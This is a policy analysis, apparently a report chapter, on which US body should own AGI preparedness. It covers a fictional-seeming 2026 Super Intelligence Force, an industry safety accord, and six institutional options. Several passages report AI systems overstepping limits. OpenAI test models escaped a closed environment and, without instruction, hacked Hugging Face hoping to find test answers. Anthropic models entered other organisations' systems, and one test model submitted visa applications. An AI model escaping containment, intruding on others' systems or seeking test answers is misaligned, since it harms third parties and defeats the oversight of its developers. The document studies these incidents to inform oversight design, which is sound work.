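Congress has much more control over a department than over a president's council. It can assign a duty to a Senate-confirmed official, question that official in public, withhold part of the department's funding until a late report arrives, and have auditors review the department's work. A Senate committee asked for the GAO review in 2024, and without it outsiders might never have learned that the Responsible AI council had stopped meeting. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* recommends that the Pentagon define the council's roles and how often it meets, and the department agreed.

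Congress can assign similar duties by law to the National Security Council's staff, as it did for the foreign-influence coordinator, but it has more trouble enforcing them. The Senate does not confirm the national security adviser, and presidents of both parties have resisted letting advisers testify about their advice. A law could require the council to discuss AGI every quarter, but a president who disliked the idea could comply with a ten-minute meeting. Congress has even less control over a body that a president creates, such as the Super Intelligence Force that Trump set up in the autumn of 2026. That force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

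A law cannot make the Pentagon's leaders think hard about AGI either, and a committee within one department has a narrower reach than the council. This committee's members all work for the Pentagon. It cannot tell the Commerce Department to test a model, and it cannot decide which agency takes charge if a company loses control of one. Section 1535 requires the report to go to Congress and the public, but not to the president or the council. The deputy secretary normally sits on the council's Deputies Committee and could raise the findings there if its chair agreed to put them on the agenda.

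## The Super Intelligence Force of October 2026

President Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, on October 4, 2026, and it met eleven days later. Congress had ordered the Pentagon to set up an AGI committee ten months earlier, but nobody outside the department knew whether the committee had met. Trump's task force did not require a law, and it made a named senior official responsible for AI in the government. However, it placed that official outside the National Security Council and set a deadline of 120 days.

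### A new official word

The name comes from a campaign Trump ran that September. He told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". About 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence". On September 29 he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), requiring federal agencies to use the winning term. The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents but exempts old rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

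The order changed the term "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" but kept the existing US legal definition, which includes fairly ordinary software that makes predictions or recommendations. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, therefore reminds its readers that the government now uses the term to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

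This is a practical problem for anyone planning for AGI. In the government's terminology, a council that agreed to meet "when super intelligence arrives" should have met years ago. The Force's name also suggests that it deals only with the most extreme systems, when it covers all of AI. But the order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until November 28, to draft a new definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. A definition that separated levels of capability would let officials write about AGI again.

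### The accord with six companies

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate document, with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It has one page of text and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that a company developing frontier models should set up:

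1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

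The first layer is better than most of what Washington had asked for since Biden's memorandum, because it applies during training. The models that had broken out of test environments that year, including the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, were not on sale. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

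However, under the accord, auditors' reports go no further than the board of the audited company, whose directors have a financial interest in releasing the model. Biden's memorandum, by contrast, required the government's testers to report the risks they found to the national security adviser.

The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves, though according to its text it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports very different readings from two people close to the agreement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Sacks is right, a task force has little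 left to do on safety beyond checking that the companies keep their word. Trump set one up within a week, which suggests that the White House did not consider the matter settled.

### Who runs the Force

Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Force. Clayton was new to intelligence work, and his Senate confirmation hearing had been in July, but he had regulatory experience as a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Trump named three others to lead the Force with Clayton: Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office; and vice chair Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, adds the vice president, the defense and treasury secretaries, and Sacks.

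The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. Its stated purpose is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. He did not say at the launch what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

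The National Security Council has no visible role in the Force, although three of its senior members, the vice president and the two secretaries, take part and sit on the council by law. The lists in news reports, which may be incomplete, do not mention the council's staff, national security adviser Marco Rubio, or the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI. The Force reports to the chief of staff, so its findings can reach Trump without passing through the national security adviser. This is quick and avoids the adviser's control of the agenda, but it also leaves the council's staff with no obvious duty to follow up once the Force has finished.

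### Four tasks and one deadline

The Force held its first official meeting on Thursday, October 15, and adopted its charter. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that adopting the charter started the 120-day period. The Force therefore has until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. If the period had started with Trump's announcement, the deadline would have been February 1.

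Gold and Ruberry describe the two studies, and Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes the work with companies:

| Task | Who leads it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Report within 120 days | The Force, chaired by Clayton | Risks and opportunities of AI, and what the federal government is responsible for |
| Risk study | The president's council of science advisers | Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; "model control and accountability" |
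| Working group on the accord | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director | The promises the six companies made |
| Reporting system for AI developers | Michael | Early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems |

The science advisers' three subjects match some of RAND's five problems better than others. Biosecurity covers an amateur with a dangerous weapon, cybersecurity covers a crippling cyberattack, and "model control" is the natural place for an AI system that resists its developers. None of the three has much to do with a gradual change in the balance of power, or with a rival government that misjudges how advanced American laboratories are. Clayton could fill part of that gap himself, because Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, had already made foreign AI threats a priority for the director of national intelligence.

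Michael's reporting system may prove the most useful of the four tasks. A council cannot respond to an escaped model it has not heard about, and until now the government has depended largely on what companies chose to disclose. The system could also last beyond the report. How well it works will depend on details such as which events companies must report, how many hours they have to do so, and who in the government must read and act on those reports.

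Its place in the government could also be a problem. Michael works for the Pentagon, which buys from the AI companies and had already declared one of them, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. An AI company might hesitate to send the Pentagon an early account of its own failures. CAISI would be a less awkward recipient, although it has less power to make anyone respond.

Almost at once, the Force had to deal with a test model at Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. The same week, the four leaders told all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". Alongside this warning, Stan cites a White House account, reported by Bloomberg, that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

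It is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning. Ferguson's commission can sue businesses that deceive consumers, so it might in principle sue a company that signed the accord and then secretly dropped its controls, for breaking a public promise. That would be a slow and untested way to enforce a safety rule. Trump had taken a tougher line two weeks before the Force's launch, when he said his government would watch the industry through the Justice Department.

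### The Council on Foreign Relations' advice

The most detailed early advice came from Vinh Nguyen, the former National Security Agency official who had also analysed NSPM-11. His *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published three days after the announcement, treats the Force as the government's attempt to put the accord into practice. Nguyen thinks most people overlooked the clause that encourages the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards. He also thinks Clayton will probably let the six companies form a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets rules for its own members.

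Clayton knows the model well from the Securities and Exchange Commission, where he oversaw the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Nguyen names five areas where an AI version could go wrong: who sets the safety standards, whether the public and allies accept it, how it responds to security incidents, how it handles open-weight models (which anyone can download and alter), and how it affects competition with China.

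He argues that nobody will trust six companies to define safety standards and then judge themselves. He expects that the companies, left alone, would measure whether AI can develop itself, how dangerous its cyber, biological and chemical abilities are, and how controllable it is. He considers this too narrow, because security agencies would also want to know whether a model can work out classified information, and civil society groups would ask about leaks of personal data. He proposes that a national laboratory such as Sandia, or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, help decide what to measure, and that a technology policy organisation represent the public.

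Nguyen's point about who judges is sound. His complaint about narrowness is less persuasive for AGI, because the three measures he expects from the companies are the ones a government preparing for AGI needs most. A longer list would serve more people, but it could also make it easier for a company to report a good overall result while its models were getting better at automating AI research.

To help the organisation earn legitimacy, Nguyen would open it to government laboratories, public interest groups, and hospitals and banks that use advanced AI. Members whose advice the companies rejected could say so publicly or take the matter to an overseer chosen by the Force. He also wants allied bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, to have a forum there. He recommends that the Force and the new organisation write incident notification procedures together.

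The comparison with finance is imperfect because an AI company can leave a voluntary accord whenever it likes. American law requires most brokers to join their self-regulatory body, and a permanent commission can reject that body's rules. Nguyen allows for this difference by expecting the Force to consider whether the government needs further powers over the organisation, in law or by order. His overseer would also need a permanent employer, and the task force cannot be one because it has four months to finish its work.

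### Speed, rank and the end of the window

The Force's main advantage is that the president wanted it. Within sixteen days of the accord, it had leaders, a charter and a first assignment for outside experts. Its members can commit their departments, which the chief AI officers in Biden's coordination group could not do. If the shortest forecasts are right, four months of work by people at this level could be worth more than a well-designed office that opens in 2028.

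All four leaders already had demanding jobs. Clayton runs the intelligence agencies, and Michael has to design a reporting system for a whole industry while overseeing the Pentagon's research. Junior staff will do much of the work, as in any task force, and then return to their usual duties. Kupor may be able to help, since the government's personnel office was already supposed to be setting up the reserve of outside AI experts that NSPM-11 called for.

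The Force's membership could also lead it to favor speed in its report. Trump put American leadership first in his description of the Force, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, had written in January that moving too slowly was the greater risk. Because the Force must report on opportunities as well as dangers, it can satisfy its instructions with a report mostly about opportunities.

The Force does well on ownership in the four-part test and has a required product, the report due in February. It has a single deadline instead of a review cycle. The published terms set no consequence for a late or empty report, although Trump and Wiles could easily embarrass Clayton over one. As of mid-October, public accounts of the charter named nobody to take over the subject after the 120 days.

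A temporary body can still have a lasting effect, as James Killian's missile panel did in 1955, but the Planning Board and the council had to turn the panel's findings into a standing duty. The lower committees that would do this work today were among those Trump's White House cut in 2025.

Someone will have to fill that role in February. The Pentagon's AGI report is due on January 31, twelve days before the Force's window closes, and Michael belongs to both bodies, so he could at least combine their findings. If Clayton wanted to keep the president's attention on the subject, he could use the report to recommend who should be permanently responsible for it and when the next review should take place.

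## Where the goal could sit: the options compared

On November 6, 2026, President Trump announced that Susie Wiles would leave the post of chief of staff for a different role (Phillips 2026, *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*). The Super Intelligence Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Wiles as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for the previous eight months. The Force's own time frame ends in February 2027.

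Six arrangements could replace it: a scheduled item for the full council, a subcommittee of ministers, a directorate under a deputy adviser, a statutory office beside the council, a lead agency that reports to the council, or another task force. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test case for each, because it was a real emergency for which the government had no procedure ready.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

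In early July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could attack computer systems. It had relaxed some of their safeguards to measure their full ability and ran them in a closed environment that should have had no internet access. According to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, the models began trying to get out around July 9. They inferred that Hugging Face, which runs the leading public library of AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and they attacked its systems between July 11 and 13. Nobody had told them to do this. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it.

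OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on July 18 or 19. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) suggests that OpenAI learned of the problem when Hugging Face publicly described the attack. On July 21, the company announced that its models were responsible. In a later technical report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The models had reached only a limited amount of Hugging Face's internal data.

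The government was poorly placed to hear about any of this. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, but OpenAI had no federal duty to report anything, and Covino and colleagues think the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state law. On June 25, two weeks before the models got out, Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran had introduced a bill to require such reports. The White House's public position on July 23 was that it was monitoring the situation (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). Members of Congress were meanwhile calling for an emergency "kill switch" (The News International, 2026, *White House tracks OpenAI breach as lawmakers push emergency 'AI kill switch'*), so they presumably did not think anyone already had clear power to order a shutdown.

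The president could not have learned on July 9, under any arrangement, of something OpenAI itself had missed. The earliest warning available to the government was Hugging Face's report to law enforcement, which described an attack by AI agents whose owner had not come forward. The arrangements differ in how quickly that report would have reached someone who understood it, and in what that person could have done next.

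### A scheduled item for the full council

Under this arrangement, the council discusses AGI preparedness on fixed dates, perhaps once a quarter, using a paper from a named department. This takes a few hours a year from very busy people, plus the staff work on the paper. The missile decision of 1955 set up a yearly version. This arrangement has more authority than any other because the president is present and can settle disputes between departments on the spot.

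A quarterly meeting schedule would have done little in July. A council that had met in late June would have met again in late September, about a month after OpenAI published its technical report. The department responsible for the paper would probably have learned of the break-in from OpenAI's public announcement. The national security adviser could have called a special meeting, and the president could then have given orders to several departments at once, but the schedule would not have required either step.

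A quarterly item is better suited to the slower problems on RAND's list, such as a gradual change in the balance of power, because no crisis puts them on the agenda. When such an item fails, it is usually because the council gets bored. Policymakers in the 1960s seem to have tired of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's yearly forecasts of nuclear devastation, and a council that hears four similar AI briefings a year could tire of them faster.

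### A subcommittee of ministers

A smaller group of ministers can meet more often than the full council and include people who do not sit on it. In Washington, the obvious addition would be the commerce secretary, whose department tests AI models. Britain has tried this arrangement twice, with Oliver Letwin's subcommittee on hazards and with the AI committee that Andy Burnham announced in November. Running it takes a small secretariat and the ministers' time.

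Such a group would have been well placed to respond in July if its chair had been paying attention. The minister responsible for law enforcement could have brought it Hugging Face's report several days before OpenAI discovered the escape, and the chair could have called a meeting that afternoon. The ministers could have used powers they already had, for example to open a criminal investigation or warn the operators of power grids and hospitals. British ministers could have agreed on a response that committed all their departments, while American secretaries would have needed the president to decide if one of them objected.

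But ministers are not experts on AI, and in a dispute over what a model had done, they might have had to take the company's word. The arrangement is also easy to abandon by accident, as happened with Letwin's subcommittee.

### A directorate under a deputy adviser

A directorate assigns the goal to permanent council staff who work on nothing else. Japan's economic security division and South Korea's third deputy adviser are working examples, as was the American pandemic directorate until 2018. Japan's division had twenty members in its second year, so a directorate costs roughly the salaries of a small team.

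In November 2025, CNAS proposed a lighter version, an interagency working group on AI and national security led jointly by the council's staff and the White House science office. The group would prepare contingency plans so that the government could act faster when a risk appeared, and it would report regularly to Congress. CNAS also wants regular exercises with companies and a review after each incident. Joint leadership makes sense because the science office knows the technology and the council's staff can take disputes to the deputies. But CNAS would also make CAISI the "interagency lead for AI risks", so each of the three offices could claim to be in charge or deny it.

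*Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, is more ambitious. It proposes that a senior member of the council's staff coordinate the creation of an AI Operations Center. The centre would follow frontier AI around the clock with the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the director of national intelligence. It would get current information from companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry.

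This centre might have made the most difference in July. If Hugging Face's report had reached the FBI, an FBI official at the centre could have passed it on the same day. Only a few companies had models capable of such an attack, so the centre could have asked each company whether any of its agents had escaped. OpenAI might then have found the escape several days sooner. The deputy adviser would have asked for a Deputies Committee meeting and left further action to the departments, because council staff cannot give orders to companies.

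An urgent warning also needs to reach senior officials quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests copying CRITIC, the system that American agencies use to send critical intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Her proposal is for a government-run AGI project, but a council could use the same kind of channel for reports from companies. It would have saved some hours in July, but the longest delay then was the week or more that OpenAI took to notice.

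A national security adviser can close or merge a directorate as easily as open one, as John Bolton did with the pandemic unit in 2018.

### A statutory office beside the council

Congress can instead create an office with its own director, duties and budget. Such an office would probably cost around $19 million a year, as the National Cyber Director's office does.

The Federation of American Scientists' report on the 2025 Capitol roundtable describes an AI hub that would fit here. It is modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which pools what different agencies know about terrorist threats. The hub would combine intelligence, operational planning and policy analysis, collect reports of threats, and support exercises across the government. A president could set up a similar hub by order, but only a law would make it difficult for the next president to abolish.

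A law could also require companies and police forces to report escaped AI systems to the office. Its director would then have known about the break-in without relying on anyone's goodwill. But the national security adviser would still have decided whether to hold a meeting, and the FBI and other agencies would have kept control of their own investigations and networks. The cyber director works under much the same limits.

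The pandemic office shows that a president can neutralise a statutory office without repealing the law that created it. A well-staffed office may instead compete with the council's staff, as the cyber director's office did under Biden.

### A lead agency that reports to the council

CAISI is the natural candidate in the United States because it already tests advanced models, but its budget is small for the task. According to CNAS, it has about $10 million a year, compared with roughly $88 million for Britain's AI Security Institute.

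The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged version of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called CAISI+. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, about seven to fifteen times the present annual budget. The money would pay for 80 to 150 technical staff and a small, very secure computing centre where they could examine a company's model without much risk that a foreign government would steal it. Congress would authorise the body for five years and have its auditors review it after three.

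The boldest part of the plan would make the director of CAISI+ the principal adviser on AI risks, by law, to both the president and the council. The director could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and convene emergency sessions of the Deputies or Principals Committee. No other proposal here would let the person who sees an alarming test result call the meeting. But many presidents would resist letting an official from a standards agency summon the secretaries of state and defense. After a couple of false alarms, the secretaries might also start sending junior staff in their place.

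In July, the director of CAISI+ could have assembled the deputies as soon as anyone reported the break-in, and the staff could have examined the models to see what else they might do. But the director could not have forced OpenAI to answer questions or shut anything down. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the White House study whether CAISI+ needs a reporting system and powers to demand evidence, like those of the board that investigates plane crashes.

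OpenAI published its own plan for a stronger CAISI in June 2026. Khan (2026) goes through it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the plan, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before their public release, but it could not block them, and a company could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan's main criticism, which is persuasive, is that the requirement would be weakest when the agency was busiest. A few days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse deployments that fail their tests.

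A test before public release would not have stopped the July break-in, because OpenAI was still testing one of the two models internally. According to CNAS, the most capable models inside companies were about two months ahead of the public ones in early 2026. CNAS and Covino et al. therefore both want to extend Trump's voluntary testing scheme to models that companies use only internally. Under OpenAI's plan, outside assessors would periodically examine internal models, but the duty to report incidents covers "deployed models", which might not include one that is still in testing.

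Expertise in one agency does not automatically reach the others. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that in the spring of 2026 the National Security Agency and CAISI had access to Claude Mythos Preview, while the cyber defence agency CISA did not. Khan adds that CAISI lacks usable clearances and channels for bringing classified information into its evaluations. She also warns that companies could shape CAISI's methods, because much of the relevant knowledge is in their laboratories.

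An agency can also lose its route to the president, as CAISI did when Trump replaced Biden's memorandum. The Federation of American Scientists expects a better agency, CAISI+, to need at least eighteen months to reach full capacity. If Congress and the administration began in January 2027, it would be ready in July 2028 at the earliest, and the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before then.

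### A temporary task force

A president can create a task force in a day, using officials whose departments already pay and support them. It therefore needs little new money, but it takes up the time of officials who already have demanding jobs.

If the Force and its planned reporting system had existed in July, OpenAI would have sent its report to Emil Michael at the Pentagon. Jay Clayton could have gathered the members quickly, and they could have instructed their own departments or gone straight to Trump. The leaders' prompt warning to AI companies in October is good evidence that they can act quickly, although a warning is easier to issue than an order.

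The obvious weakness of a task force is that its duty ends at the deadline. If agents broke into another company in July 2027, the Force's 120 days would have been over for five months, and its members might remember the subject but would have no duty to deal with it. Wiles's move shows that even before the deadline, a task force can lose the person who makes others cooperate. A task force works best as a way to choose and set up one of the other arrangements.

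### Objections to using a security council

**The council is overloaded.** A war or a hostage crisis will always take priority over AGI, and the American council has fewer staff than it had in 2024. This is a good reason not to give the council technical work, which its staff have neither the time nor the skill to do. But a dispute between the Pentagon and the Commerce Department over an escaped model would reach the president anyway. Preparing for it takes a few hours of senior officials' time a year, provided that an agency or directorate does the work in between. Without that support, adding AGI to the council's agenda would make little difference.

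**A council works in secret and is hard for legislatures to oversee.** Members of Congress already had this complaint in the summer of 2026. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials were working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Some secrecy is useful, because companies are more likely to report their failures through a secure channel. The regular reports to Congress that CNAS recommends would help with oversight. Congress can also question an agency director much more easily than a national security adviser. But a council will never be as open as an ordinary department, so it is a poor place to make industry-wide rules.

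**It frames AI as a contest with rivals.** People who work on security look for adversaries, and an official who sees AI as a race may think every precaution helps China. The Hugging Face case doesn't fit that view well. An American company's models attacked another American company, and a Chinese open model helped with the defence, as Sherman (2026) notes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. Hugging Face said that restrictions on the leading commercial models had hampered its response.

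Keeping AI away from the council would not remove the rivalry, though. In September, when the council had little visible role in AI policy by then, Trump cited competition with China to defend his hands-off policy after the summer's hacks (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable argued that competition between companies, more than between governments, was setting the pace. They still worried that states might take dangerous steps to get ahead, or enter a conflict by accident because of how their AI systems behaved. A security council is one of the few places where a government can weigh those dangers together. CNAS recommends working with adversaries on how to respond to AI incidents as they happen, which would almost certainly need the council's approval.

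**It neglects jobs and rights.** Khan makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's plan, which defines safety in terms of catastrophes and leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. She grants that a narrow task is easier to carry out. A council should probably accept the narrow task, since a security committee would run employment policy badly and in private. But some social effects could weaken the state itself. The Foundation for American Innovation warns, for example, that cheap AI lawyers could swamp the courts. The council also needs someone at its meetings who will object when an emergency measure goes too far, because a power to shut down AI systems or demand companies' data could do a lot of harm if misused.

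One objection is that AGI is too vague to plan for. The Federation of American Scientists replies that officials can take "no-regrets" steps, which are preparations worth making whether AGI arrives in two years or twenty. Its main examples are exercises and plans for a loss of control. This is a good answer for planning but a weaker one for law, which needs more precise definitions. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of the incidents it covers. Planning can proceed without that precision. In 2024, officials could have planned for an American company's AI agents breaking into another company without the developer's knowledge. The scenario would have sounded speculative, but they could have prepared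 for it without agreeing on what AGI is.

A single plan would not cover every case either. *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article on the site of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that in the incidents at Anthropic, a supplier had mistakenly left the models with internet access. A council that planned only for models that escape on their own would have overlooked the supplier's mistake.

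**Council staff should coordinate and not operate.** The usual cautionary example is from the 1980s, when members of Ronald Reagan's council staff ran secret arms sales to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. A 24-hour AI centre could also drift into operations if officials assigned to watch companies started giving them instructions. Council staff should receive warnings, ask questions, call meetings and check what departments have done, while agencies with legal powers and technical staff test models, defend networks and investigate companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's plan could fit this division, since a council official could help set up the centre and leave an agency to run it.

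### The six options side by side

The ratings below are judgements based on the cases and proposals above. Accountability means how easily a legislature can find out what happened and question the person responsible. The options can be combined. CNAS pairs a White House working group with a stronger CAISI, and some other body has to write the paper for a scheduled council item.

| Option | Speed | Authority | Expertise | Durability | Accountability |
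|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled council item | Slow between meetings | Highest, since the president can decide | Low, depends on who writes the paper | Low without a law | Low |
| Subcommittee of ministers | Fast if the chair is active | High | Low | Low, can lapse unnoticed | Moderate in Britain, low in the United States |
| Directorate | Fast, with daily monitoring | Borrowed from the adviser | Moderate | Poor in the United States, better so far in Japan and South Korea | Low |
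| Statutory office | Moderate | Advice and coordination | Moderate, depends on funding | Hard to abolish, easy to leave empty | High |
| Lead agency | Fast to assess, slow to move other departments unless it can call a meeting | Narrow | Highest | Fairly good, though it can lose its route to the president | High |
| Task force | Fastest to set up | High while the president is interested | Borrowed | Ends with its deadline | Low |

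## What keeps a preparedness goal from being neglected

A government can assign AGI preparedness to a suitable office and still let the work lapse within a year or two. British ministers stopped meeting about pandemics and the White House pandemic office lost its staff, though neither government had concluded that pandemics were no longer dangerous. The causes of such lapses are fairly ordinary, and governments have at least nine safeguards against them, though officials can get around every one.

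### Why preparation loses

Urgent work can displace preparedness because it has deadlines and people waiting for it. British officials left pandemic planning to work on Brexit without anyone having to claim that flu was unimportant. AI was in a similar position early in 2026. In February, five months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that business and technology circles were obsessed with the risks of AI, while the subject "hardly registers in the White House and Congress".

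Successful preparation is also hard to recognize. *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), from the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes how the better officials handle a threat, the more their precautions look like an overreaction, which makes it harder to take precautions next time. The problem is worse for AGI, because if a council spent three years preparing for a loss of control and none happened, nobody could tell whether the preparations had worked or the danger had never been real.

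Staff turnover does less visible damage, because knowledge that was never written down leaves with the staff. After the White House dismissed the US National Security Council's technology director in 2025, a successor could have read Biden's AI memorandum in an afternoon, but would not have known which companies returned calls or which test results had worried people.

### What voters reward

Elected leaders may have another reason to put off preparation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared election returns with federal disaster spending in American counties outside Alaska for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separated relief, which pays for damage after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. It compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings, to see whether the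 president's party did better where spending had risen.

Increasing disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was worth about 0.77 percentage points of a county's vote to the incumbent president's party, or roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of almost 16 to 1.

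That was a bad deal for the public. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending cost about $6.7 million and prevented about $49.4 million of damage over the next four-year election cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. They put the saving at about $15 per dollar when they include later years, assuming a 4 per cent interest rate and 6 per cent annual depreciation. These are averages, and a government that already funds its most urgent projects would save less per dollar on the next one.

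The two researchers also tested several explanations. Voters ignored even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so difficulty in working out whom to thank is probably not the main reason they did so. Relief won votes only when it came as direct payments to individuals, not when it was collective, such as clearing debris. That is discouraging for AGI preparedness, which consists of plans, tests and exercises and involves no such payments.

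The main criticism is that election returns do not show what voters want. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, asked Americans in two national surveys. Large majorities wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less money for other programmes. Respondents also preferred prevention to relief and rewarded hypothetical candidates more for it. People give up nothing by saying this in a survey, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on prevention passed as often as other ballot measures. They suspect that voters hear less about prevention because reporters cover the aftermath of a flood and not the building of a levee. They also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

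The two studies can both be right, since voters cannot reward work they have never heard of. If so, publishing more about preparedness would help. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) is less encouraging. In its mathematical model, politicians know their own motives but voters cannot be sure of them. Fully rational voters can be certain that leaders spend too little on prevention and still re-elect them at very high rates. Gilens and colleagues group this with research on voters who suspect that governments will waste or steal prevention money. Publicity alone would not be enough for such voters, who would also want independent confirmation that the money had been well spent.

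All this research concerns storms, floods and disease, which most voters have some experience of. Public attitudes to preparing for AGI could be quite different.

### A duty, an owner and a budget

A legal duty keeps preparedness work going until somebody repeals the law or breaks it. Otherwise, the work ends if a new president or adviser does nothing. Congress's law on foreign influence campaigns imposes such a duty, whereas Biden's memorandum on AI lasted only until the next president replaced it.

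Officials usually evade a legal duty by doing exactly what it says and no more. Basumallik and colleagues describe the steps that Congress required of the Pentagon's AGI committee as fairly minimal. Officials can also evade a duty when the law defines its terms narrowly. In a different section of the same defence act, Congress told the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but counted a system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department used it each year, and left out systems used solely for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. The Pentagon could assess every system the law covers without examining these. A law on AGI preparedness should therefore define its scope by what a system can do.

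A named senior owner helps because colleagues know whom to ask, and because one person's reputation suffers if the work stops. Oliver Letwin's hazards subcommittee in London did not last long after he left. Governments usually evade the requirement by leaving the post empty, filling it with an acting official, or giving it to someone whose main job is something else. A president can prevent a gap by attaching the duty to a post and naming a stand-in who takes over automatically when that post falls vacant. There is no equally simple way to stop a busy owner from ignoring the subject.

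Funding keeps staff working on a goal when senior officials are occupied with other things. It probably helped the American cyber director's office through its months without a confirmed head, but it did not protect the cyber defence agency CISA from deep cuts. A government can also leave a programme short of staff by not filling posts or by lending its people elsewhere.

A budget line can also keep its label while its money goes to something else. Healy and Malhotra found this problem in their data. Federal spending on preparedness, including grants to fire departments, rose from $1.75 per person before the 2000 election to $3.55 before the 2004 election. But most of the fire department money was for terrorism preparedness. Excluding those grants, spending on natural disaster preparedness fell from $1.59 per person to $0.53. A budget line called "AI security" could likewise grow while the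 money for AGI planning disappeared, so the line needs a narrow description.

### Reports and rehearsals

A fixed reporting cycle makes a council review a subject on schedule, even when no event has prompted it. Eisenhower's National Security Council used one for long-range missiles and another for the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's forecasts, until policymakers apparently tired of them.

Boredom is the main weakness of a regular report, because a bored official can change the date on last year's text and send it again. The official responsible for an AGI report could be required to begin with what has changed since the last one and end with at least one decision for the council. The council would then find it harder to "note" the report without acting on it.

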